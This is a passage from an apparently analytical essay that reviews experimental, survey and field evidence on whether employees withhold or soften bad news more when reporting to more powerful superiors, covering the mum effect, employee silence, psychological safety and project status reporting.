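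The effect of a wider power gap would be hard to detect in this set-up, because only 26 per cent of participants told Lester the bad news even when he had no power over them. If giving him power over them halved that share to 13 per cent, an experimenter would need about 145 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Rosen and Tesser had 19 people in their bad-news group. A small experiment that finds no effect of rank is therefore only weak evidence that rank has no effect.

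People are more reluctant to give bad news to the person it affects than to a bystander. In a follow-up that Tesser and Rosen ran with Mary Conlee in 1972, participants sat in a waiting room with two other people, one of whom was expecting news. Both left, the news arrived, and one of them came back. When the bystander returned, 85 per cent of participants said that the other person's call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the person concerned returned, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. Something similar may happen in companies, where the head of another department could hear about a failing project before the manager who owns it. That would look like fear of the manager even if nobody was afraid.

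People also hold back bad news from recipients they will never meet. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more of the cards that had good news for the recipient than of those that had bad news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid.

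How much a boss's power adds to people's reluctance to share bad news should depend on why they are reluctant. People who fear blame should be more reluctant when the listener can punish them. But that power gives no extra reason for silence to someone who wants to spare the listener's feelings. That person might even be more candid with a boss than with a friend, if they care less about upsetting the boss.

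Researchers disagree about which motive for withholding bad news matters more. In a 1980s experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, participants had to give test-takers their results. When participants thought the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror, they were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones. When they thought they were out of sight, they delivered both equally fast. Bond and Anderson concluded that people keep quiet about bad news to avoid looking callous.

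Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found more evidence of kindness than of self-protection. The study analysed responses from 309 students, who imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's final exam mark, that the friend needed 75 per cent to graduate on time, and that the friend was now asking about it. Their reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did, with standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12. But a student who fails an exam has little reason to blame a classmate for it, while a chief executive whose product has failed may have plenty of reason to blame the engineer who reports it.

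In Dibble's data, whether the news was good or bad accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in how reluctant the students felt to share it, but only 11 per cent in how likely they thought they were to do so. Many people evidently expect to overcome their reluctance, at least when a friend asks them directly.

If both motives are at work, replacing a friend with a boss in an experiment increases fear and probably reduces tenderness, and the two changes could cancel out. Ideally, an experiment would compare how people give bad news to two near-strangers, only one of whom has power over the messenger.

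### From colleagues to superiors

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, wrote that the relationship between subordinate and supervisor "appears to intensify the mum effect". They traced the idea to the psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued in 1950 that hierarchy within a group automatically discourages free communication, especially criticism from low-ranking members.

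Arthur Cohen tested something close to the SNAFU principle in *Upward Communication in Experimentally Created Hierarchies* (1958). He had people in a low-ranking group write to a higher-ranking one. The higher-ranking group could promote some of the writers, while the others had no chance of moving up. Those who could be promoted wrote friendlier, less critical messages. Both kinds of writer addressed people of higher rank, so rank alone can't explain the difference.

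Cohen's experiment varied how much the superiors could do for the writers, so it is more useful than most later work for testing whether distortion grows with the power gap. It supports that claim for one part of power, the power to promote. But people who hope to join a group may come to like it, and would then write warmly without calculating what they might gain. A friendly, uncritical note also isn't necessarily inaccurate. To show upward distortion, Cohen would have had to give the writers a definite piece of bad news and count how many left it out.

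Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts came closer to measuring omission in three experiments published in 1974. Participants decided what information to pass on, and the researchers compared messages sent up, sideways and down. Participants were more likely to leave out unfavourable information when sending messages up. Because the experiments included messages between equals, the ordinary mum effect, a general reluctance to pass on bad news, can't explain this result. The experiments are evidence that people withhold more bad news from superiors, but they don't show whether withholding increases as the power gap grows.

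In the laboratory part of a study published in 1978, O'Reilly found that participants who had little trust in the receiver suppressed more information, especially information that made them look bad. Two superiors of the same rank may therefore get quite different reports from the same person, so rank does not reliably predict how much a superior hears. In Rosen and Tesser's experiment, Lester's bad news did not reflect on the person who carried it, but an engineer who reports a fault often has to report her own mistake. Some of the suppression on the way up may therefore come from people protecting their reputations, which they might also do in front of colleagues.

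People can handle bad news quite differently when they deliver it to subordinates rather than superiors. Head and colleagues ran an exercise with 160 students, 35 of whom played middle managers. A vice president, played by the experimenter, decided on budget requests for pay rises and equipment, and the middle managers had to give the decisions to their subordinates in person, by memo or by telephone. The managers delivered bad news face to face significantly more often than by the other methods, and by two to one when it concerned pay, although the researchers had expected them to use memos.

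The middle managers were told to pass on every decision, so they could choose only how to do it. That may be why they didn't show the reluctance that Rosen and Tesser observed in participants who hadn't been made responsible for telling Lester anything. An explicit duty to report might also considerably reduce reluctance to pass bad news upward. Head and colleagues could have tested this by having the middle managers report failures to the vice president, which would also have been an easy way to test the direction claim.

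### Refusing an improper request

Some of the most carefully reported null results concern telling someone that what they want is wrong. In *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, Bisel and Kramer (2014) presented 234 working adults with a request for company money. In one version, a boss asks the office manager to write him a cheque for a personal lunch. In the others, the request comes from a coworker or a subordinate. Participants were randomly assigned to a version. All of them read that the expense clearly broke company policy and that paying it would leave no discretionary funds for the rest of the month. They then wrote what they would say.

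The sample included only people who agreed afterwards that the request was unethical, yet 86 per cent of them didn't say so in their replies. Most cited company policy instead. The table shows how often people gave each reason, by the requester's rank.

| Reason in the reply | Share of all replies | Difference by the requester's rank |
|---|---|---|
| The request is unethical or wrong | 14% | Not significant |
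| It breaks company policy or rules | 68% | Not significant |
| It would harm the organisation financially | – | 30% to a boss, 3% to a coworker, 8% to a subordinate |

The first row counts against the direction claim. People avoided raising the moral objection almost regardless of whom they were talking to. Bisel and his co-authors call this the moral mum effect, and they had found the same null result in 2011 with a different sample of 195 working adults.

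But neither experiment can exclude a moderate effect. Each of Bisel and Kramer's groups had about 78 people. With roughly 14 per cent of replies including a moral objection, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 11 percentage points either way. Even if replying to a boss had halved the rate of moral objections, from 14 to 7 per cent, the researchers might easily have missed it.

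The sample selection could also hide an effect. The researchers removed 37 people who said, after writing their replies, that the request wasn't unethical. Some of them may have talked themselves into that view because the request came from the boss, in which case the study excluded people whose judgement was influenced by rank.

The third row supports the claim that people soften bad news more when speaking to superiors. Subordinates were far more likely to give the boss a financial excuse, and the 2011 experiment had the same result. The excuse was true, since the scenario mentioned the shortage of funds, but it could mislead, because a boss who hears that there is no money this month may ask again next month. Bisel and Kramer also cite an experiment by Ploeger, Kelley and Bisel (2011), in which subordinates refused unethical requests in more indirect or equivocal language than coworkers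 or supervisors did.

Ploeger and colleagues use the term "hierarchical mum effect" in the title of their paper, and Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012) use it for a reluctance to disagree with supervisors that leads subordinates to keep silent or equivocate. The experiments provide better evidence of equivocation than of silence, because all of these participants were writing a reply to a direct request and could hardly stay silent. The results therefore can't show how many subordinates would have raised the matter unprompted.

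Even the evidence on softening is less clear outside the laboratory. In *Appeasing Equals*, Fragale, Sumanth and colleagues (2012) pointed out that earlier researchers had mostly asked people to imagine an interaction, and that many had compared messages to superiors only with messages to subordinates. Those studies found more deference to superiors than to subordinates, but because they left out messages to equals, they couldn't show who received the most deference. Fragale and colleagues therefore studied a year of real e-mails from a trading division of the energy company Enron, and e-mails that professionals in various organisations had sent to their superiors, subordinates and equals. They looked for hedges such as "I'm not sure I agree" and other wording that signals a willingness to yield.

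Fragale and colleagues found that people deferred most to those of equal or similar rank. They attribute this to rivalry, since two analysts compete for the same promotion and neither is clearly senior, while an analyst and a chief executive both know who ranks higher. The pattern was strongest among people who worried most about keeping their status.

The bluntness of the messages to superiors is some evidence against the claim that bad news is softened on its way up, because hedging is one of the main ways to soften it. The evidence isn't decisive, since a hedged e-mail can still contain all the facts. Subordinates who decide not to mention a problem also leave no e-mail to study, so the messages to superiors may be blunter partly because the most nervous people never wrote them. Still, a subordinate's careful wording doesn't prove fear, since the same person may write just as carefully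 to colleagues.

### Who pays for objecting

The expected-punishment model makes distortion depend on what speaking up costs and what silence costs. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, ran three experiments on how those costs vary with the objector's power. In the first, working adults recalled a time when they had noticed unethical behaviour by a coworker and done nothing about it. They then rated a different coworker who had either objected or gone along. Random assignment determined whether they had to think of someone with formal authority or someone with none. After exclusions, 239 people remained. These are the average ratings of the other coworker's warmth on a seven-point scale:

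| | Went along | Objected |
|---|---|---|
| No formal authority | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| High formal authority | 4.00 | 4.43 |

Objecting lowered onlookers' ratings of a junior person's warmth by about half a point and raised their ratings of a senior person's warmth by slightly less. Silence had the opposite effect. Wellman and colleagues suggest this is because people expect leaders to take a stand and juniors to carry out instructions.

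The penalty on juniors is the weaker half of the result. It is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for how well the rater got on with the coworker beforehand, although the overall interaction between rank and objecting remains without that control. The raters were also recalling different events, and junior employees may object to different things than managers do.

The two later experiments avoided the second problem by showing everyone the same event. In one, 202 full-time employees did an online hiring exercise with racist and sexist undertones, then read the response of an earlier participant who had either completed it or refused. In the other, a member of a virtual team refused to finish a project because of concerns about child labour. Both experiments found the same pattern in how willing people were to insult, pressure or be unfriendly to the objector, and the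 third experiment also found it in how they behaved.

These results support one of the assumptions behind the graded claim, that people with less power suffer more for speaking candidly. But the penalties came from onlookers who had gone along with the conduct being complained about, and the experiments didn't vary the power of a boss receiving the complaint. If much of the punishment for speaking up comes from colleagues, a manager's sincere promise not to retaliate will remove only part of the risk. An employee who complains to the manager in private may also be safer than one who does so in a meeting.

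### Feeling powerful

Other researchers have studied people's sense of their own power, which may differ from how much power they have. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan (2015) found that people who felt less powerful were more likely to keep silent, but that this effect was weaker when the listener seemed open to hearing them. This fits the Jargon File's version of the SNAFU principle better than Celine's, because a receptive boss can partly make up for the power gap.

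Feeling powerful also affects how people listen. Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2013) found that formal leaders who felt more powerful talked more. Their teams saw them as less open, communicated less freely and performed worse. Kelly See and colleagues (2011) found that power made people more confident in their own judgement, less willing to take advice and, as a result, less accurate.

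In both cases, a leader can end up badly informed even if nobody distorts a report. A leader who talks through most of a meeting leaves little time for bad news, and one who ignores advice gains nothing from receiving it. Both habits could also lead subordinates to distort their reports later, once they learn that their warnings have no effect.

*Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, warns that much of the experimental work on power's harmful effects is open to demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researcher expects and behave accordingly. For example, participants who are asked to recall a time when they felt powerless, and then asked whether they would speak up, can easily guess the expected answer. Those who give that answer to please the researcher, who is in a position of authority, would be behaving as the SNAFU principle predicts, but their answers would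 be poor evidence of how people speak to their bosses.

The review also criticizes researchers for neglecting the effects of actual power when real incentives are at stake. To test whether honesty falls as the power gap grows, a researcher could let the receiver take away none, a quarter or all of the sender's earnings, tell the sender a fact that the receiver won't like, and count how often the sender passes it on. The researcher would also have to vary how often the receiver learns the truth anyway. Otherwise, the experiment would show only the effect of power when senders can lie safely.

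### From one hour to a career

Most laboratory encounters last less than an hour, and the participants never meet again. The usual objection is that such experiments understate the risk of giving a boss bad news, because a boss in a scenario can't block a promotion, give a bad reference or hold a grudge. If reporting a fault cost an engineer 1 per cent of her pay every year because her boss never quite forgave her, she would lose a fifth of a year's salary over 20 years, far more than any experimenter is likely to put at stake.

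But a long career also allows more time for hidden faults to be discovered. If a fault has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance of discovery within 20 years is about 64 per cent. In a one-hour experiment, it is close to zero unless the researcher builds discovery into the design. Laboratory experiments therefore tend to understate both the penalty for bad news and the penalty for hiding it, and nobody can tell from their results alone which penalty matters more in a career.

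Repeated dealings also let people learn how a particular boss handles bad news. A new employee can mention a small problem, see how the boss reacts, and then decide whether to mention a large one. Over the years, one boss could come to hear more bad news than another with the same powers, a difference that would not show in a single encounter. Simulations with clinicians, and Reitzig and Maciejovsky's experiment on steeper hierarchies, are closer to real working conditions.

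Experiments also leave out how a boss's power affects who works for them. Random assignment gives powerful and weak bosses a similar mix of timid and outspoken people, which isolates the effect of power on the people assigned. Companies don't assign people at random. If outspoken engineers resign from departments with domineering managers, or never get promoted in them, those managers will hear less bad news than an experiment would predict, even if no engineer has become less honest.

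## Workplace surveys on what employees keep from their bosses

Unlike laboratory experiments, surveys reach employees who have worked under the same boss for years and whose careers are at stake. But the researcher does not know what information the employees had, as an experimenter would, and has to ask them what they left out of their reports. They may have forgotten it, feel ashamed of it or never have thought of it as an omission.

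### Ambition, trust and influence

In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read asked managers in industrial companies and their superiors how difficult the managers' various work problems were. He took agreement between them as a sign of accurate reporting. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less he and his superior agreed. The link was stronger among managers who distrusted their superiors, though ambition seemed to reduce agreement even where trust was high.

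Read's measure doesn't require anyone to admit to lying, but it counts some honest disagreements as distortion. Suppose a production manager thinks his worst problem is an unreliable supplier, while his superior thinks it is absenteeism. The manager may have hidden the supplier's failures. Or he may have reported them, and the superior considered them less serious or wasn't listening.

Read measured ambition, not power, but a boss who controls promotions has more power over someone who badly wants one than over someone who retires next year. In the expected-punishment model, ambition raises the loss *L*. Read's result therefore indirectly supports the graded claim, unless ambitious managers hide their difficulties from everybody. He could have checked that by also asking the managers' colleagues.

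In 1973, Athanassiades also treated distortion as a way for subordinates to get what they need. He linked it to insecurity, ambition and more authoritarian workplaces. The last link is the closest to the claim that distortion increases with the power gap. But he compared different people in different workplaces, not the same people under bosses with different amounts of power, so the link could partly reflect insecure people ending up in authoritarian workplaces.

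In *Failures in Upward Communication in Organizations* (1974), Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly tested three possible causes of poor upward communication together: lack of trust in the superior, the superior's influence over the subordinate's career, and the subordinate's ambition. They used questionnaires, so the same employees rated their bosses and described how they communicated with them. The results clearly supported lack of trust as a cause, and gave weaker support for influence and ambition.

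This result counts somewhat against the claim that distortion grows with the power gap, because influence over a subordinate's career is the closest measure of power asymmetry in these early surveys. It doesn't refute the claim, though, because almost every boss has a good deal of influence over careers, and a survey can't detect the effect of something that hardly varies. If influence and distortion correlated at 0.4 across all bosses, a sample whose bosses varied only half as much in influence would show a correlation of about 0.21.

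Some of what Roberts and O'Reilly attributed to trust may also be due to power. Hubbell (2000), in *Why Do Subordinates Lie to Their Superiors?*, proposed a model in which organisational conditions affect how trustworthily the superior behaves and how well superior and subordinate get on, which in turn affect whether the subordinate tells the truth.

### What employees remember keeping quiet about

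Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken's theory of employee silence, set out in *Organizational Silence* (2000), moved attention from the individual subordinate to the whole organisation. They argued that employees talk to one another, watch what happens to those who complain, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They expected silence to be more widespread in centralised organisations and in those whose managers differ demographically from the staff.

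With Patricia Hewlin, they then interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. Only about half felt generally comfortable raising problems, and nearly a quarter said flatly that they didn't. The interviewees gave these reasons for keeping quiet, often more than one each:

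| Reason | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would change nothing | 25% |
| They feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

Only nine of the 40 interviewees mentioned the kind of threat Celine had in mind. One of them, a chemist at a biotechnology firm, said that managers took mental notes and held criticism against people. More interviewees worried about their reputation. The interviewers concluded that a bad label can lead colleagues to stop trusting and cooperating with someone, which hurts the person's work and chance of promotion. Many of these colleagues are peers, which fits Wellman and colleagues' finding that onlookers punish junior objectors.

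The most common forbidden topic was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 per cent of interviewees mentioned. One consultant kept quiet about a senior colleague she thought incompetent because she didn't want to look like a complainer or hurt his feelings. Surveys that count such cases together with late projects and faulty products will overstate how much operational news bosses miss. Many interviewees who were selective about what they raised said they could discuss specific tasks and projects but not wider problems in the organisation.

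The 85 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because the question was whether interviewees had ever felt unable to speak, and they had spent an average of four years in their jobs. Someone who had noticed 50 problems and raised 49 would count among the 34. The participants were also volunteers from part-time MBA classes who knew the topic in advance, and people who had felt unable to speak may have been more likely to volunteer. The researchers thought the sample was more likely to understate the problem, because business students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

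Either way, the interviews support only the existence claim, since nobody asked what the same people kept from their colleagues.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows the true number of problems. Suppose two employees each say that they kept quiet about five problems last year. If one noticed six problems and the other noticed 50, the first hid 83 per cent and the second 10 per cent, yet both would get the same score on a questionnaire that asks how often they stayed silent. This could distort a study of power and silence if powerful bosses run the departments with the most problems. Their staff would report more silence even if they passed on the same share of bad news as everyone else.

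A survey can partly overcome this by asking managers as well. *Critical upward feedback in organisations* describes a healthcare organisation where 146 staff filled in a questionnaire, 15 gave long interviews and 36 took part in focus groups. It found that informal feedback to senior managers was mostly either absent or inaccurately positive, and that the senior managers didn't realise it. This matches what Celine predicted for people at the top, but the study covered only one organisation and didn't measure how feedback varies with power.

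### Beliefs that nobody tests

Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 thought their colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Several had learned from other people's experience to stay silent. One woman in finance knew the boss had told a colleague who complained to expect nothing more, so she decided not to try.

In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified beliefs about speaking up that employees apply without having tested them on their current boss. Employees believed they shouldn't criticise something the boss may have helped to create, raise a problem without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in public. They also assumed that speaking up would hurt their careers. These beliefs helped to explain silence even after accounting for the other factors the researchers measured.

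In the expected-punishment model, such a belief can be enough to stop someone from reporting a problem. The programmer in the earlier example reported a fault because reporting it was worth 10 to her and her expected loss was only 6. If she wrongly puts the chance of punishment at one in two instead of one in five, her expected loss rises to 15 and she says nothing. She is then less likely to discover her error, because her boss has no chance to respond well to the news.

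If people carry fixed rules about speaking up from one job to the next, their silence will depend mainly on whether they are talking to a boss, and only loosely on how much that boss could do to them. Surveys would then support the claim that bad news travels upward less truthfully, but show little or no effect from the size of the power gap. A manager who wanted more candour could also give up some formal power without anybody noticing.

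### The boss's boss

Most surveys ask about "your boss" or "management", so they can't compare superiors who have different amounts of power. A 2010 study by Detert and Linda Treviño came closer to such a comparison. They interviewed 89 people in four units of a large technology company, chosen as matched pairs with high and low scores on the company's own survey about speaking up. Psych Safety's summary of the study, *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, reports that when employees explained their views on speaking up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them almost as often as their immediate boss.

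When employees explained why they kept quiet with their immediate boss, futility outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1, mostly because they expected the boss to be unable to act. With leaders further up, fear outweighed futility, and employees who thought speaking up was futile expected the leader not to care.

This ratio doesn't show whether fear grows with power, because it can change even when the amount of fear stays the same. Suppose employees mention fear ten times and futility 18 times when they discuss their immediate bosses, and fear ten times and futility eight times when they discuss leaders higher up. Fear is now mentioned more often than futility, though the number of mentions of fear hasn't changed. Senior leaders can approve a budget or overrule another department, so a complaint to them is less likely to be wasted, and that alone could produce the reversal.

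Detert and Treviño also traced much of the fear of senior leaders to a nearly automatic deference to authority rather than to anything those leaders had done. A divisional head who is as approachable as a supervisor may therefore still hear less from employees. Unfamiliarity could add to this, since employees see their supervisor every day and have more chances to learn what annoys him. To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of power, a researcher would need to study junior managers whom employees hardly know, or senior ones whom they know well.

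Detert and Treviño found that formal channels such as hotlines, ombudsmen and scripted meetings with senior leaders could make employees feel less safe, because they suggest that speaking up is risky. One employee wanted to know who paid the ombudsman's salary. The manager whose reactions mattered most varied by unit and was not always the highest-ranking. In manufacturing it was the plant director, and in research and development it was the divisional leader, because they could resolve their unit's main uncertainties.

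### Fear, futility and correlations

Most of the quantitative work measures psychological safety, the belief that one can admit a mistake or raise a problem without suffering for it. *Psychological safety* (Capezio, Barends and colleagues, 2024) reviews 89 studies for the CIPD, a British professional body for human resources staff. The table gives some of the review's correlations with psychological safety. Each figure except the last comes from a single study, and where a row has two figures, they come from different studies.

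| What the study measured | Correlation with psychological safety |
|---|---|
| Trust in the supervisor | 0.69 |
| Leadership that shares power with subordinates | 0.63 and 0.42 |
| Abusive leadership | −0.35 |
| Power distance, or how unequal people take power to be | −0.36 |
| Speaking up (a meta-analysis) | 0.24 |

People who see a wide power gap feel less safe, which fits the graded claim. But the perceived gap accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation in safety, compared with 48 per cent for trust. Feeling safe is also different from speaking up. The two correlate at 0.24 in the meta-analysis, so safety accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in speaking up. Power could still affect what people report in other ways, but these figures don't establish a strong effect through safety.

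*Et tu Brute?* lists the main leader-related predictors of silence from a recent meta-analysis: abusive supervision, authoritarian leadership, the quality of the relationship between leader and subordinate, and trust in the leader. These describe how bosses behave or how well they get on with their staff, but don't measure how much power they have. Bosses can be considerate or abusive whether they have wide powers or hardly any.

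Many of these correlations also suffer from common-method bias, which arises when the same person answers both sets of questions by the same method, often at the same sitting. An employee who has had a bad week may rate the boss as unfair and also recall often keeping quiet. If mood accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in answers to each question, the answers will correlate at 0.3 even if fairness has no effect on silence. That is nearly as large as the correlations for abusive leadership and power distance.

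Capezio and colleagues rated the overall quality of the evidence as rather low. Most of the studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so they can't show whether fear causes silence or whether people who keep quiet for other reasons later explain it as fear. Capezio and colleagues still call their evidence that safety enables people to raise concerns "compelling", but the correlations are compelling evidence only for the weaker conclusion that safety and candour tend to occur together.

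*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) reports a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much employees speak up and how much they withhold. Researchers had previously treated the two as opposites. But an employee can raise ten problems a month and withhold another five, while a colleague who raises none may have none to report. A manager who hears a lot of criticism therefore can't conclude that nobody is holding anything back.

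The two also have different causes. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, which summarises the paper, gives these shares of the variation that the predictors explained:

| | Share due to expecting to make a difference | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These figures are shares of the variation that the predictors explained, not of all the variation between people. If the predictors together explained 20 per cent of the differences in silence, safety would account for 17 of those 20 percentage points. The contrast still matters for the SNAFU principle, which is mainly about information that people hold back. Silence is much more closely linked to fear than to futility, so studies that measure only how often employees speak up may understate the role of fear. There are many such studies. The meta-analysis drew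 on more than 50,000 respondents for voice and about 12,500 for silence.

Sherf and colleagues then followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. Feeling unsafe predicted later silence, but silence didn't predict feeling unsafe later. This makes it less likely that people invent fears to justify their silence. The employees were still reporting on themselves, though, and someone inclined to describe the workplace negatively in one survey may do so again in the next.

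People who point out problems may have good reason to be afraid. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine's *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* separated suggestions for improvement from warnings about problems and harmful practices. Employees who made more suggestions tended to have better job performance, while those who gave more warnings tended to have worse. Where the boss rates performance, a low rating may be the punishment for bad news. Struggling employees may also complain more, or people in failing departments may both perform badly and have more to warn about.

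### Troubled software projects

Reports on software projects are easier to check against the truth, because the system eventually works or it doesn't. Mark Keil, Jeff Smith, Charalambos Iacovou and their co-authors have spent years studying why executives learn so late that a system won't work. In some of their studies, participants read about a project heading for failure, imagine that they work on it, and say whether they would report the trouble. Because the researchers decide the state of the project, they can tell when a participant would withhold bad news, although people may be more willing to report it in a hypothetical case than at work.

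In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), Smith, Keil and Gordon Depledge varied how much harm the failure would do and whether somebody had behaved wrongly. Greater harm and wrongdoing each strengthened people's sense that somebody ought to report the problem, which made them more willing to report it themselves. An experiment by Bernard Tan and colleagues (2003) varied whether the organisation welcomed bad news and whether management could find out the truth another way. Both affected people's willingness to report. The second factor is *q* in the expected-punishment model, the chance that a hidden fault comes to light, so the result supports the idea that a boss with good independent information gets more honest reports.

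Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers, who admitted biasing their status reports 60 per cent of the time. Optimistic bias was twice as common as pessimistic bias, so about 40 per cent of reports were too rosy and 20 per cent too gloomy. The gloomy reports don't fit the fable of the growing plants. A manager who exaggerates a delay may want more money or time, or hope to look good when the project finishes early, which is closer to preference divergence than to flattery.

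The researchers also separated bias from honest error. A project manager may misjudge a project's condition and then also shade the report. The researchers estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of biased reports were accurate, and that this happened when a pessimistic slant cancelled out the manager's mistake. An executive who compared reports with outcomes would mistake those reports for honest ones.

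In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article for executives that draws on their earlier research, Keil, Smith, Iacovou and Ronald Thompson warned that putting a senior executive in charge of a project may increase misreporting. They said subordinates are less inclined to report accurately to a sponsor or project leader whom they see as powerful. This is the most direct survey evidence for the claim that truthfulness falls as the power gap grows, because it concerns differences between superiors and deals with status reports rather than general feelings about speaking up.

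Snow, Keil and Wallace's survey found no significant difference in bias between high-risk and low-risk projects. This counts somewhat against the objection that companies give their most powerful executives the most troubled projects, where there is more bad news to hide. Common-method bias is harder to dismiss, since a project manager who feels intimidated may both overrate the executive's power and remember more of his own evasions. A stronger study would use company records to measure the executive's power, such as the authority to set bonuses, and an independent audit to measure the project's condition.

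Armies are a natural place to study large power gaps, but *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* didn't compare superiors with more and less power, so it offers little evidence on whether distortion grows with the gap. The study used a questionnaire to measure how inclined senior civilian employees of the US Army were to distort negative reports to superiors. It found no conclusive link between this inclination and the quality of their relationship with the superior, how far they felt in control of events, how much they enjoyed thinking, or how well they tolerated ambiguity. There were only weak correlations with two parts of the questionnaire. The lack of a conclusive link with relationship quality is hard to reconcile with the findings on trust, though career-minded officials may be cautious about admitting on a form that they mislead their superiors.

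### Seniority and dissent

Jessica Kennedy and Cameron Anderson examined principled dissent, their term for objecting to practices on ethical grounds, in three studies described in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior* (2017). In survey data on more than 11,000 US federal employees, those of higher rank were less likely to engage in such dissent. Two experiments then showed that holding high rank caused the reduction. If fear of superiors were the main obstacle to candour, people should instead dissent more freely as they rise.

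The survey result might arise because organisations promote people who don't make a fuss, as Raemon's hypothesis about middle managers suggests, so that dissenters never reach senior posts. Such selection can't explain the difference in the experiments, where the experimenter placed people in high or low positions.

Kennedy and Anderson argue that senior people dissent less because they identify more with the organisation or group, and so judge its practices more kindly. A senior manager may say nothing about misleading sales calls, for example, because she has come to see them as normal. Fear of punishment would be a poor explanation here, because Wellman and colleagues found that the senior people who dissented less also had less to fear from objecting.

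This doesn't contradict the direction claim or the graded claim, because dissent is different from reporting upward. In *Power and Dissent*, Kennedy (2012) defined dissent as disagreeing with a value, goal or practice that most of a group embraces. The rest of the group usually knows about the practice already, so they learn from an objection that somebody thinks it wrong, but may learn no new facts. Kennedy and Anderson also varied the speaker's rank, not the listener's power.

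People can also distort a report without meaning to, which neither Celine nor the Jargon File mentions. If the senior manager leaves the sales calls out of her report to the chief executive, he will know less than she does, even though no one has threatened her and she doesn't feel she is hiding anything. A promise of no retaliation would not change her report, but she might change it if the chief executive asked exactly what the sales staff tell customers, or if someone with no attachment to the company listened to the calls.

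The two sources of silence can add up along a chain of command. Suppose factory staff notice 100 problems but are too afraid to report 30 of them to a vice president, who considers 40 per cent of the remaining 70 too normal to mention. The chief executive hears about 42. Removing the staff's fear would raise that to 60, and replacing the vice president with someone who recognised every problem would raise it to 70. The vice president's silence is therefore more harmful than the staff's in this company, even though the vice president has the least reason to be afraid.

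Employees' identification with their organisation also complicates any survey that compares silence across ranks. Promotion usually narrows the gap between an employee and the top, which should reduce fear, but it also strengthens attachment to the organisation, so fewer things seem worth reporting. The two effects could cancel out. If a survey then found that clerks and vice presidents stayed silent equally often, this would look like evidence against the claim that silence increases with the power gap, even if every one of them would have said less to a more powerful boss.

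## A company's records and a laboratory test of steeper hierarchies

Surveys depend on what employees remember keeping from their bosses. A company has a better record if it makes managers log each decision to forward or drop an idea. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, used such a log to test Sah and Stiglitz's prediction that middle managers in steeper hierarchies forward more ideas. Organisational psychologists expect them to forward fewer, because they fear criticism or feel they can't control the outcome.

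### Nearly 10,000 employee ideas

The company sold consumer goods, was based in Europe and employed about 50,000 people in 66 countries. In 2006 it began inviting staff to suggest improvements to its products and processes in return for gifts and recognition. An employee described an idea in about 50 words on an online form, and the system assigned it to middle managers, who usually worked nearby.

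The manager who evaluated an idea judged whether it was useful for the local business and whether it might be useful more widely. The manager and colleagues of the same rank decided what to do with locally useful ideas. Ideas that might be useful more widely went to superiors, who assessed them again without the manager. Ideas that met neither test went no further. Managers approved about half of the ideas. Of those, 56 per cent went only to superiors, 35 per cent stayed with local managers and 9 per cent went to both, so superiors saw roughly a third of the ideas that managers evaluated.

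Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 ideas and 110 middle managers, spread over three product divisions. They measured each division's steepness by counting the units in each layer, multiplying each count by the layer's rank from the bottom, and adding up the results. In their example, a division has two subdivisions in its upper layer, one with five subsidiaries below it and the other with three. The bottom layer has rank 1 and the upper layer rank 2, so

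steepness = 2 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (5 + 3) = 12.

They first estimated how inclined each manager was to send ideas up, allowing for each idea's subject, the length of its description and how similar the manager was to the person who submitted it. They then compared managers in different divisions, allowing for the division's size and the manager's gender, length of service and optimism. Each extra point of steepness lowered the inclination to send ideas up by 0.015, with a standard error of 0.006. Steepness had no visible effect on ideas the same managers decided on with their peers, which makes it less likely that managers in the steeper divisions were simply harsher judges.

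Reitzig and Maciejovsky estimate that adding one manager at the second-highest level of a division would cut the number of ideas passed up by roughly 10 per cent. This follows if that level has a weight of 2 in the index. The extra manager would then raise the index by 2 and lower the chance of forwarding an idea by 3 percentage points. Managers normally forwarded a third of ideas, so that is a drop of about a tenth.

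### Problems with the field study

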